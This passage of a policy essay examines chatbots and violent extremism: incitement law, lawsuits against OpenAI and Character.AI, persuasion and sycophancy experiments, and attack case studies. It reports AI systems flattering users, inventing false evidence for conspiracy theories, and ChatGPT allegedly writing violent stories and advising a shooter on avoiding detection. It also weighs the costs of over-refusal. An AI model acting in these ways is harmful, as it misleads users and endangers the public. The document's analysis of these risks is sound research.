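The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 countries, considers whether a restriction was necessary in a democratic society and proportionate to its aim. It has no single test for incitement. In *Leroy v. France* (2008), a cartoonist had drawn the attack on the World Trade Center with a caption implying that everyone had dreamed of it. A Basque newspaper published the drawing two days after the attack. The court accepted the cartoonist's €1,500 fine, partly because of the timing and the region's history of political violence.

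In *Gündüz v. Turkey* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey for convicting the leader of a religious sect who had called for sharia law on live television. He hadn't called for violence, and the other guests on the programme could argue with him. A chatbot that presents the same view alongside objections would be more like that debate than a sermon is.

In 2012 a group of experts convened by the UN human rights office adopted the Rabat Plan of Action. The plan, which is not binding, interprets a treaty that requires countries to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. It recommends that courts consider the context, the speaker's standing and intent, the content and form of the speech, how far it spread, and how likely it was to lead to harm. Recklessness is not enough to establish intent. The speech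 must create a real risk of harm, but nobody has to have acted on it. The argument for human extinction doesn't single out any group, so the plan doesn't apply to it.

After the Rwandan genocide, judges in the media case had to decide what counted as incitement. In 2003 the international tribunal convicted Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, two founders of the radio station RTLM, and Hassan Ngeze, the editor of *Kangura*. Their crimes included direct and public incitement to commit genocide. On appeal in 2007, judges overturned several of the convictions and cut Nahimana's sentence from life to 30 years.

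The appeal judges held that hate speech is not in itself incitement to genocide, although a coded call for killing can be if the audience understands it. They found that prosecutors had proved incitement for some of RTLM's broadcasts during the killing, but for none before 6 April 1994. The tribunal could punish only crimes from 1994, so it couldn't convict Ngeze of incitement for publishing the "Hutu Ten Commandments" in 1990.

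The judges also treated incitement and causation separately. They upheld Ngeze's conviction for incitement in *Kangura* articles from 1994 but overturned his conviction for instigating genocide through the newspaper, because the evidence didn't show that those articles had contributed significantly to the killings. The convictions for incitement therefore don't depend on how many people RTLM drew into the genocide, which researchers dispute.

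### One pamphlet under three tests

Suppose a man hands out 500 copies of a pamphlet in a town market. He has written that migrants are an invading army, that the men who burned down a migrant hostel in another town last year are heroes, and that every patriot should follow their example. He does not name a target or a date.

In the United States the First Amendment would almost certainly protect him, even though he may well want more hostels to burn, because he is calling for crimes at some indefinite time, as Hess was.

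In Britain he would probably be guilty of encouraging terrorism. Arson meant to intimidate migrants for a political cause fits the legal definition of terrorism, and he has praised it as an example to follow. Prosecutors would need to prove only that he was reckless about encouraging readers. He might also be guilty of stirring up racial hatred.

Under the Rabat Plan, the result is less clear.

| Factor | The pamphlet |
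|---|---|
| Context | A recent arson attack makes imitation more plausible |
| Speaker | A stranger with no following |
| Intent | His call to copy the arsonists suggests that he wants violence |
| Content and form | Open praise for a crime, with a direct appeal to readers |
| Extent | 500 copies in one market |
| Likelihood | Hard to judge without a target or a date |

A court could reasonably decide either way. If the leader of a large party read the same text on television during a week of riots, the case for prosecution would be much stronger.

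Small changes to the facts would affect the American result too. If the man read the pamphlet to an angry crowd outside a hostel at night, he would be like Mill's speaker at the corn dealer's house, and a prosecutor could probably prove all the elements of *Brandenburg*. If he added a page on making petrol bombs, the reasoning in *Rice* could apply to that page, and in Britain his readers might commit an offence by keeping it.

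### Who intends what a chatbot writes

If a user asks a chatbot to write this pamphlet and then hands it out, courts can apply these tests to the user. The tests are much harder to apply if a chatbot urges its user to burn down a hostel, because the user is the audience and perhaps no human wanted him to receive that message. Adam Kunz, a former lawyer who studies cults and coercion, told McHugh that coercion requires intent, which he thinks AI can't yet have. Incitement under *Brandenburg* also requires intent.

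A court could consider the company's intent instead. But its staff usually don't know about the conversation and have tried to train the chatbot not to encourage violence. A terrorist group that built a chatbot to recruit attackers would have the necessary intent, although American prosecutors would still have to prove imminence.

The lawyer Jay Edelson is suing OpenAI on behalf of the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. He told McHugh that the industry's free-speech defence is "really weak", because the law can punish a person for encouraging a suicide. A Massachusetts court sentenced Michelle Carter to prison in 2017 for urging her boyfriend to kill himself. She was convicted of involuntary manslaughter, which required prosecutors to prove that she acted recklessly but not that she intended his death. Recklessness still requires awareness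 of a risk, and Carter knew whom she was talking to and what he was doing.

Negligence avoids this difficulty because a claimant doesn't need to show that anyone at the company wanted or even noticed the harm. She has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her through that failure. A claim of defective design treats the chatbot as a product, like a car with bad brakes, and typically requires showing that the company could have built it more safely. Both kinds of claim focus more on how the company designed and supervised the system than on what a message meant.

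American courts have been reluctant to treat words as defective products. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that product liability law doesn't cover the ideas in a book. A chatbot's maker can argue that it doesn't cover a chatbot's answers either.

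An analysis published by AEI, an American think tank, identifies two further obstacles. Many things contribute to a suicide, so causation is hard to prove. And if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most negligence claims will probably fail unless the claimant also meets the demanding test for incitement.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on whether chatbot output is protected speech comes from a lawsuit over a suicide. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had spent hours talking to one of its AI characters. She also sued Google, which had links to the company.

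Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's claims, just as it had barred earlier suits over music, films and video games. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) describes how the defendants compared the company's AI characters to the computer-controlled characters in a game. Garcia replied that the output of a system that predicts text is not protected speech.

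In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all the claims proceed. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (Brittain, 2025) reports that she wrote that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM" are speech. Her ruling was more cautious than McHugh's description of it as a rejection of the free-speech defence. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", and, according to WUFT (2025), she also found that the company could rely on its users' right to receive it. She treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, not the ideas its characters expressed, which is consistent with the mushroom case.

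Conway also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting. Goldman explains in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway relied partly on an alleged 2021 warning from Google employees that people might read too much meaning into a model's text. A company's internal safety warnings can therefore become evidence that it knew of a danger, which might discourage staff from writing them down.

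No appeals court decided whether Conway was right about speech. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reported in January 2026 that the parties had agreed to settle and that the court had dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case.

There are some good arguments for protecting AI output as speech. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who filed a brief supporting Character.AI, emphasises the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The decision rested on the American readers' rights, so it didn't matter whether the foreign authors had any. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that denying protection would be worse, since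 a government that could treat AI output as mere conduct could decide what chatbots may tell people.

This concern is reasonable, because if chatbot output were not speech, a legislature could forbid chatbots to discuss socialism, and users would have little basis for a challenge. But the First Amendment does not block every lawsuit over speech. People can be sued over fraud, threats and instructions like those in *Hit Man*, even though all of these consist of words. Courts could hold that the First Amendment generally protects what a chatbot writes and still allow claims over operational help.

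### Lawsuits over attacks

Families and governments have also sued OpenAI over violence by ChatGPT users. In September 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported 30 new suits over one school shooting, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* lists her claims as including negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, which means handing something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi has replied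 that the First Amendment can't shield the company. A survivor filed a separate suit in August.

Florida itself sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* calls it the first such suit by a state. Florida accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, which may be difficult to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by providing the group with the same services as everyone else. Florida could answer that ChatGPT gives each user a tailored reply, which is more direct help than hosting a post.

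The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence, mainly for not telling the police about a user whose account it had already banned. In September OpenAI argued that the cases should be heard in British Columbia, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. If the U.S. court agrees, the First Amendment will probably matter much less to the outcome. The province disagrees and has filed its own suit in California.

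In a further motion that became public on 7 December, OpenAI argued that it had no duty to alert the police. California's highest court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens, but OpenAI contends that it has no such special duty. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

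A therapist knows her patients and has only a few dozen of them, but a duty on OpenAI to report every alarming conversation would produce an enormous number of false reports because of the base-rate problem. These claimants can still argue for a narrower duty, because OpenAI's staff had already singled out this user and discussed calling the police. The court had not ruled on the motion when it became public, and none of the suits over attacks appears to have reached trial.

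Jacqueline Scott Corley, the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases, has already had to separate dangerous instructions from other dangerous material. On 3 December she ordered the claimants to make public their court filings that quote the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the few passages she let them black out included "tactical advice and operational guidance" on weapons. Her order did not decide whether the complete chat logs would become public.

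The suits mostly allege practical help, encouragement of a user's own plans, and failure to alert the police. They don't claim that a chatbot should never explain a violent doctrine, so a win for the claimants would not make such explanations unlawful, though it might make companies nervous about them.

### British plans for standalone chatbots

Britain intends to regulate chatbots in advance instead of relying on lawsuits. The Online Safety Act already covers chatbots that search the internet or let users share content, but not a standalone chatbot that only generates replies. Parliament gave ministers the power to close this gap in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. A government consultation on how to use that power opened on 8 December and runs until 26 January 2027. The government plans to put regulations before Parliament next year.

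Companies covered by the rules would have to assess the risk that their chatbots produce illegal content and take steps to reduce it. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) states that the regulator, Ofcom, could fine companies that fail to do so up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The announcement emphasises child sexual abuse material and encouragement of suicide, but illegal content under the Act also includes terrorism offences.

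Intent is again a problem here, because encouraging terrorism is a crime only if someone is at least reckless. For content from automated tools, the Act requires companies to consider the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the tool. With a chatbot, that could be the user who wrote the prompt or the company that trained the model, and the choice could determine whether the content is illegal. If the new regulations leave this unclear, a cautious company may block anything that resembles praise for terrorism, including a historian's summary of such praise.

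### Why a legal minimum doesn't decide what a chatbot should write

*Brandenburg* limits what the state may punish. The Court protected a Klan leader because it didn't trust governments with power to jail people for their opinions. It didn't suggest that television stations had to broadcast him. Likewise, OpenAI can refuse to write the hostel pamphlet even though an American may lawfully hand it out. If courts decide that a chatbot's output is its developer's own speech, that right to refuse will be even stronger, because American governments can rarely force anyone to speak.

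Courts also decide a different question from the one a developer faces. They require intent because it is unfair to punish a person for harm he didn't mean or foresee. A developer deciding how a model should reply isn't punishing anyone, and a reply can push a desperate user towards violence even if nobody intended it. Courts also have months to examine the facts of a case, but a chatbot has to answer within seconds, usually with only the information the user has chosen to give.

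A company also shouldn't refuse everything that might lead to a lawsuit. A bereaved family can sue over a harmful answer, but a student whose chatbot won't explain a manifesto usually can't sue anyone. So lawyers who want to minimise the company's costs will tend to favour refusal, even where an answer would do more good than harm.

The Rabat Plan distinguishes three kinds of speech: speech that should be a crime, speech that might justify a civil suit or an administrative penalty, and lawful speech that still raises concerns about tolerance and respect for others. A request for a chatbot to defend the claim that migrants are an invading army, without any call for violence, will often fall into the third category. The company then has to choose between answering, refusing and arguing back on grounds other than the law.

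## How a chatbot differs from a book

A company can't simply copy a library's rules when deciding what its chatbot may write about a violent doctrine. Unlike a book, which is the same for every reader, a chatbot answers questions, adapts to the user and often agrees with him. The conversation is private and can go on as long as he likes. Any of these differences could make a dangerous idea more persuasive, though some could also help a chatbot argue someone out of one.

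### Does a conversation persuade more than a text?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, in which language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of talking to one. Conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than its written message did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more than its message did. More than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

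A conversation usually contains more than 200 words, so some of this advantage may come from its length. The experiments didn't compare a conversation with a whole book.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that adapting a model's argument to a participant's personal details increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. Packing the replies with facts and evidence worked much better, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

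These results give little support to the fear that a chatbot will find each user's psychological weak spot. A more realistic worry is that it will produce a dozen plausible claims faster than anyone can check them, and a dozen more when the user objects. A pamphlet can also contain bad statistics, but it can't respond to a sceptical reader's objections.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

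Some dangerous ideas, including the *Protocols*, are conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can make people believe one. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

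Participants in the first experiment talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Their belief in the theory started at about 55 on average. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it. The difference between the sizes of these two effects was small enough to be due to chance. The standard GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and about as effectively, so the safeguards made very little difference.

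| Model | Change when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which promoted the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude, Gemini and Grok tried to promote the theory in 88 to 97% of conversations. The researchers had allowed all four models to invent evidence, and more than 80% of the claims that Gemini and Grok made for the theories were false, compared with 41% of Claude's and under 4% of GPT-5.2's.

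Claude's willingness may seem surprising, since Kowal and colleagues found that Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation. A developer's safeguards can evidently cover violent doctrines but miss the false claims that some of those doctrines rely on.

The 13.6-point increase in the first experiment was g = 1.19 in standardised terms. Comparing this with the average of 0.08 in the experiments on radicalising media, about a fifteenth as large, is misleading because Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure. The participants' initial ratings were therefore close together, with a standard deviation of about 11 points (13.6 ÷ 1.19), which made the standardised effect larger. If ratings in the general population had a standard deviation of 30, the same increase would be g = 0.45. That would still be a large effect for one conversation,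 but on belief in a single claim, whereas the media experiments mostly measured broader attitudes to violence.

### Misleading people with accurate claims

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the increase in belief by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, and made little difference to how well the chatbot argued against the theories. The share of clearly false claims in favour of a theory fell from 23% to 6%.

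Part of the improvement came from the chatbot not trying to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts, and belief fell by about 14 points. But even when the chatbot did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as the standard model.

The remaining effect shows that a chatbot can mislead people without making false claims, by picking out suspicious facts and leaving out the context that explains them. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering". Propagandists do something similar when they pass on accurate news reports of attacks on a group. A fact-checker checking each claim separately might find nothing wrong. A developer who wants to prevent this has to consider whether the argument as a whole is misleading, which is much harder to automate.

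### Corrections, trust and sharing

In the first experiment, one group heard the chatbot argue for the conspiracy theory. The researchers then told this group that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about six points below its level before the experiment. This is encouraging for anyone who wants chatbots to rebut false claims, but the correction came immediately, and participants knew that the first chatbot had deceived them. Someone who hears a conspiracy theory from a chatbot at home may never get a correction.

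The conversations moved some people much further than others. Hearing the case for a theory instead of the case against it made an estimated difference of 39.1 points among the most persuadable quarter of participants and 17.5 points among the least persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent users were harder to move. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference. A company therefore can't easily identify its most persuadable users from their politics, but their trust in the chatbot may be a clue.

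It is unclear whether people like a chatbot more when it promotes a theory. In the first experiment, they rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and its arguments as stronger. But in the paper's combined analysis of all four experiments, the chatbots that argued against the theories got higher ratings.

The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion of participants who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After a chatbot argued for it, the proportion rose by about nine points with Claude or Grok, but the change was not statistically significant with either of them or with Gemini. People were therefore more willing to believe a theory privately than to support it publicly,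 and posting is a much smaller step than violence.

All the participants were undecided adults, so the results may not apply to committed extremists or to teenagers. The experiments also didn't measure whether anyone supported or committed violence, and someone can become convinced that the moon landing was faked without becoming dangerous.

### Conspiracy theories after two political attacks

Another set of experiments did include questions about political violence. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited people who held conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Each experiment took place within 11 days of the attack, when little was known about the attacker's motives. The first had 472 participants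 and the second had 1,042.

One group talked to a chatbot that tried to reduce their belief in the conspiracy. Another read a list of the known facts, and a third talked to a chatbot about something unrelated. Compared with the third group, the first group's belief fell by about seven points in both experiments. The chatbot also reduced belief more than the list did, by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 in the Kirk experiment.

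The list is closer to a book than to the unrelated conversation, so this is further evidence that replying matters. But it was only a list of facts, and a well-written, persuasive article might have done better. After the attack on Trump, the chatbot relied less on evidence than in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more often asked questions and emphasised how little anyone knew. A chatbot can therefore be persuasive even with few facts.

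The lasting effects were mixed. Two months after the attack on Trump, people who had heard the chatbot's case were less likely to believe that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no significant effect on what people believed about a church attack in Michigan a few weeks later, but it slightly reduced their belief in conspiracies generally.

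Support for political violence didn't change in the Kirk experiment. Few participants supported it to begin with, so it had little room to fall. The result is consistent with the weak link between beliefs and violence found in other research, but it doesn't show what would happen if a chatbot tried to increase support for violence.

### What happens when the chatbot agrees

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the chatbot which side to take, but in ordinary use a chatbot may simply take the user's side. This tendency, called sycophancy, comes partly from training, because people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas.

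Rathje and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots (*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*). Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased, but they considered the challenging one highly biased.

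The researchers separated two parts of sycophancy, praising the user and giving facts that support the user's view. The one-sided facts made opinions more extreme, and the praise made the conversation more enjoyable. Praise could also do harm by bringing the user back for more one-sided facts. A developer who removed only the praise would leave in the one-sided facts that changed people's opinions.

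Sycophancy can also make people less forgiving. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace.

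Books can also give a reader one-sided facts, and most people choose books they expect to agree with. But a chatbot can agree with a particular user that his classmates have wronged him, which no book can do, and personal grievances seem to matter in many attacks. Neither of these studies measured support for violence, and the second involved ordinary quarrels, so the idea that sycophancy turns a grievance into something worse is still a guess.

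### Why conversations between two AI agents are weak evidence

Researchers can't ethically try to radicalise people, so some have tried to radicalise language models instead. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) set up conversations between two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model released in 2024. One copy played a persona based on the age, religion, politics and other details of a real survey respondent. The other tried to make the persona's beliefs more extreme over 30 turns. They repeated this with 3,309 personas.

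The personas' answers became more extreme, especially when the second model built on a belief that already mattered to the persona. The personas offered more money and time for their beliefs and became more willing to go to war. In the main comparison, support for violent protest rose only slightly relative to a neutral conversation.

Many of these beliefs were harmless, such as that retirement improves people's lives or that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Real people rarely become more willing to fight a war because someone has agreed with them about retirement. The result probably reflects a model's tendency to go along with a conversation. A model playing a person also has no friends to talk it out of anything and no fear of prison.

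Seckin and colleagues mainly draw conclusions about AI agents, where the risk is that one agent might manipulate another into spending its user's money. Their experiment can suggest hypotheses to test on people, such as whether it is easier to intensify an existing belief than to create one, but it can't be used to estimate how many people a chatbot would radicalise.

### Privacy and unlimited patience

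Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, argues that a chatbot can be both an instrument for someone who already wants to attack and an "environment" that changes a user's intentions. Like ISD, he worries about users who grow attached to a chatbot that keeps agreeing with them. He adds that each conversation starts from whatever the last one made seem normal, and that friends and relatives can't push back because they don't know what the user is discussing. Users also come to regard the resulting beliefs as their own, which makes those beliefs harder to challenge.

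Some of this is plausible. A friend will eventually tire of hearing the same complaint, but a chatbot will carry on, and its safeguards may weaken in a long conversation. But Varga describes the framework as partly an extension of older theories about radicalisation, and his evidence that chatbots have this effect comes from case studies of attackers. He also developed a system for monitoring conversations with AI, so he stands to benefit if people accept that existing methods miss these conversations.

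The claim about ownership of beliefs is hard to reconcile with the experiments on conspiracy theories, in which people readily gave up a new belief when they learned that a chatbot had misled them. Months of conversation might have a different effect, but the experiments on persuasion tested brief conversations, a weakness they share with experiments that show people a single propaganda video.

Books offer privacy too. Someone who reads a manifesto alone in his bedroom is probably harder to detect than someone who talks to a chatbot, since the publisher can't see him reading. A conversation with a chatbot is more private than a post on a forum, but the company that runs the chatbot can usually read it. The company may therefore notice a plan for violence, and it then has to make the difficult decision of when to tell the police.

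### What the counts of attacks include

Attackers have used chatbots. The London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of publicly known cases where terrorists, other violent extremists or mass attackers got operational help from AI. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) puts the total at more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The tracker doesn't estimate how many of those people would have lived if the attacker had not had a chatbot.

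A narrower count comes from *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research centre in The Hague. It identifies at least 11 terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, and analyses 12 violent plots in which chatbots gave support. One recent case it mentions is that of a teenager arrested in Montreal in August. Police suspect the teenager of planning a school attack, possibly using AI.

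Both organisations looked for operational help, so it is not surprising that they found it. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a database of plots from 2025 with the same focus, in which attackers used AI to learn about methods, picture the attack and refine their plans. If a chatbot converted someone to a violent doctrine but he planned his attack without it, he might not appear in any of these counts.

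The counts will also rise as more people use chatbots. If 60% of teenagers use them, we should expect about 60% of teenage attackers to use them too, even if chatbots have no effect on violence. Wells (2025) makes a similar point in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* and warns against treating every new case as a sign that terrorists are innovating. As of September 2025, he had found no public case in which AI provided a capability that would have been hard to get another way.

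That judgement may be out of date. ICCT cites later research in which Boko Haram militants told interviewers that they used chatbots "a lot" to improve their weapons and tactics. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, July 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism found an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT for research before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. In both cases, the users already belonged to a violent movement.

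A lone attacker may want support as well as information. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, says that "virtual planners" in conflict zones used to contact people on social media and urge them to carry out attacks. He thinks lone attackers now turn to chatbots for some of the same support, though he doesn't think chatbots have replaced these planners. A human planner sets out to encourage violence, while an ordinary chatbot might do so only because it goes along with the user.

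### Planning, encouragement and conversion

A chatbot could contribute to an attack by helping to plan it, by encouraging an aim the attacker already has, or by converting him to a dangerous idea. Only conversion would be a strong reason to stop chatbots from explaining such ideas, because developers can deal with the other two by training the model to refuse operational help and not to encourage violent plans.

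The table covers five well-known cases. "Alleged" means that the claim comes from a lawsuit and no court has ruled on it.

| Case | Help with planning | Encouragement of an existing aim | Conversion to a new idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, 2021 | None reported | Yes | No clear evidence |
| Florida State University, 2025 | Alleged | Alleged | No clear evidence |
| Palm Springs, 2025 | Yes | None reported | No clear evidence |
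| Pirkkala, 2025 | Yes | Unclear | No clear evidence |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | Alleged | Alleged | No clear evidence |

The last column partly reflects how people investigate attacks. Police look for evidence of planning, and families sue over conduct that courts might punish. To show conversion, an investigator would need to know what the attacker believed before he first discussed the subject with a chatbot, and good records of that are rare.

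### Windsor Castle

According to Varga, Jaswant Singh Chail exchanged about 5,000 messages with his Replika chatbot, Sarai, before he took his crossbow to Windsor Castle. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it later told him his plan could work.

This is the clearest case of encouragement, but the idea seems to have been Chail's own. He wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians. Before he created Sarai, he had already tried to get jobs that would bring him close to the royal family. He was also psychotic, so it is hard to say how much the same replies would have affected a mentally healthy user.

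### Pirkkala and Palm Springs

In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. He had used ChatGPT during about six months of preparation. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that he used a chatbot to refine his plan and a manifesto, and that the attack resembled other violence motivated by hatred of women.

The manifesto makes this case harder to classify. Help with a plan is operational, but someone who spends months putting his grievance into words may become more committed to it. If Shiffrin is right that people need to express their thoughts to judge them, writing can also lead someone to reconsider. Public accounts don't show which effect the chatbot had, or whether it ever objected to what he wrote.

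The same month, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He died and several other people were injured. He had used a chatbot to research explosives, as Varga describes, so this is a case of help with planning.

This case is also the closest to the philosophical argument for human extinction. The bomber left a recording complaining that nobody had asked for his consent before bringing him into the world, and the FBI described his views as nihilistic. He went from the claim that it is wrong to create people to attacking a clinic that helps create them, a step the argument doesn't support. His writings also mentioned the recent death of a close friend, so a personal crisis may have contributed.

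This attack is a reason to take seriously the risk that someone will act on such ideas. But the attacker's known use of AI was to research explosives, and he could find people who shared his beliefs elsewhere online. A chatbot that refused to discuss the ethics of having children but answered his questions about explosives would have refused the wrong request.

### Florida State University

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the widow Vandana Joshi's claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Her suit also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. In *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, Sutton (2026) describes a similar claim about planning by a survivor, who is suing OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies.

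OpenAI's defence that it could not have known what the user was planning is more plausible if he asked a series of questions that each seemed innocent than if he stated his intention. The defence also concerns what the company knew, not how the replies affected him. A chatbot could encourage someone without any employee noticing.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people, including five children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for activity related to gun violence, and the company had closed it, but she opened another.

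The husband of a murdered educational assistant made new allegations in an amended complaint that became public on 8 December. The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter, lawsuit alleges* (2026) reports his claim that Van Rootselaar repeatedly asked ChatGPT for stories in which she committed gun violence, and that it wrote them. In one she murders a child, and in another she attacks a shopping mall. When she wrote that she also planned to attack a real mall, the chatbot allegedly replied that it was "not turning you in".

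According to AP's *ChatGPT helped Canada school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), the filing also quotes chat logs in which she told ChatGPT why she had lost her first account and it advised her on how to avoid detection in future. If this is accurate, ChatGPT gave her practical help as well as encouragement.

OpenAI accuses the claimants of quoting selectively. In a motion filed two days before the new complaint, it said that none of her messages mentioned the school or any of the claimants. According to the Canadian Press, OpenAI also claims that in the full record of one quoted conversation, ChatGPT refused to engage with her "harmful and dangerous" talk and implored her to get help.

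Both sides could be right about the messages they quote. A chatbot can refuse more than 1,800 prompts, as OpenAI says this one did, and still write a violent story in reply to others. Readers can't tell from the number of refusals how bad the other answers were, or from the worst answers how often she received answers that bad.

She couldn't have found these stories in a library, because she was their main character. Plenty of novelists write about murderers, and a chatbot that refused all violent fiction would be useless to them. But a user who repeatedly asks for stories in which she herself kills people, and then mentions a plan to do it, has given the chatbot much stronger evidence of danger than a single request for a thriller would. Unlike a book, a chatbot can take account of what its user has just said, and the safest response to her would have depended on using that information.

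She asked for the stories, and they may have strengthened a wish to kill that she already had. The allegations don't suggest that ChatGPT persuaded her to adopt a doctrine. She might also have carried out the attack without the stories. The complete logs could show who first raised the idea of violence and how ChatGPT's replies changed over the months, but not what she would have done if ChatGPT had refused every time.

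## Does refusing reduce harm?

When a chatbot refuses to defend a violent doctrine, the user may still want the defence. The refusal reduces harm only if he doesn't go on to find a similar defence or a worse source elsewhere. It must also prevent more harm than it causes to the other people the chatbot turns away, such as historians and worried parents.

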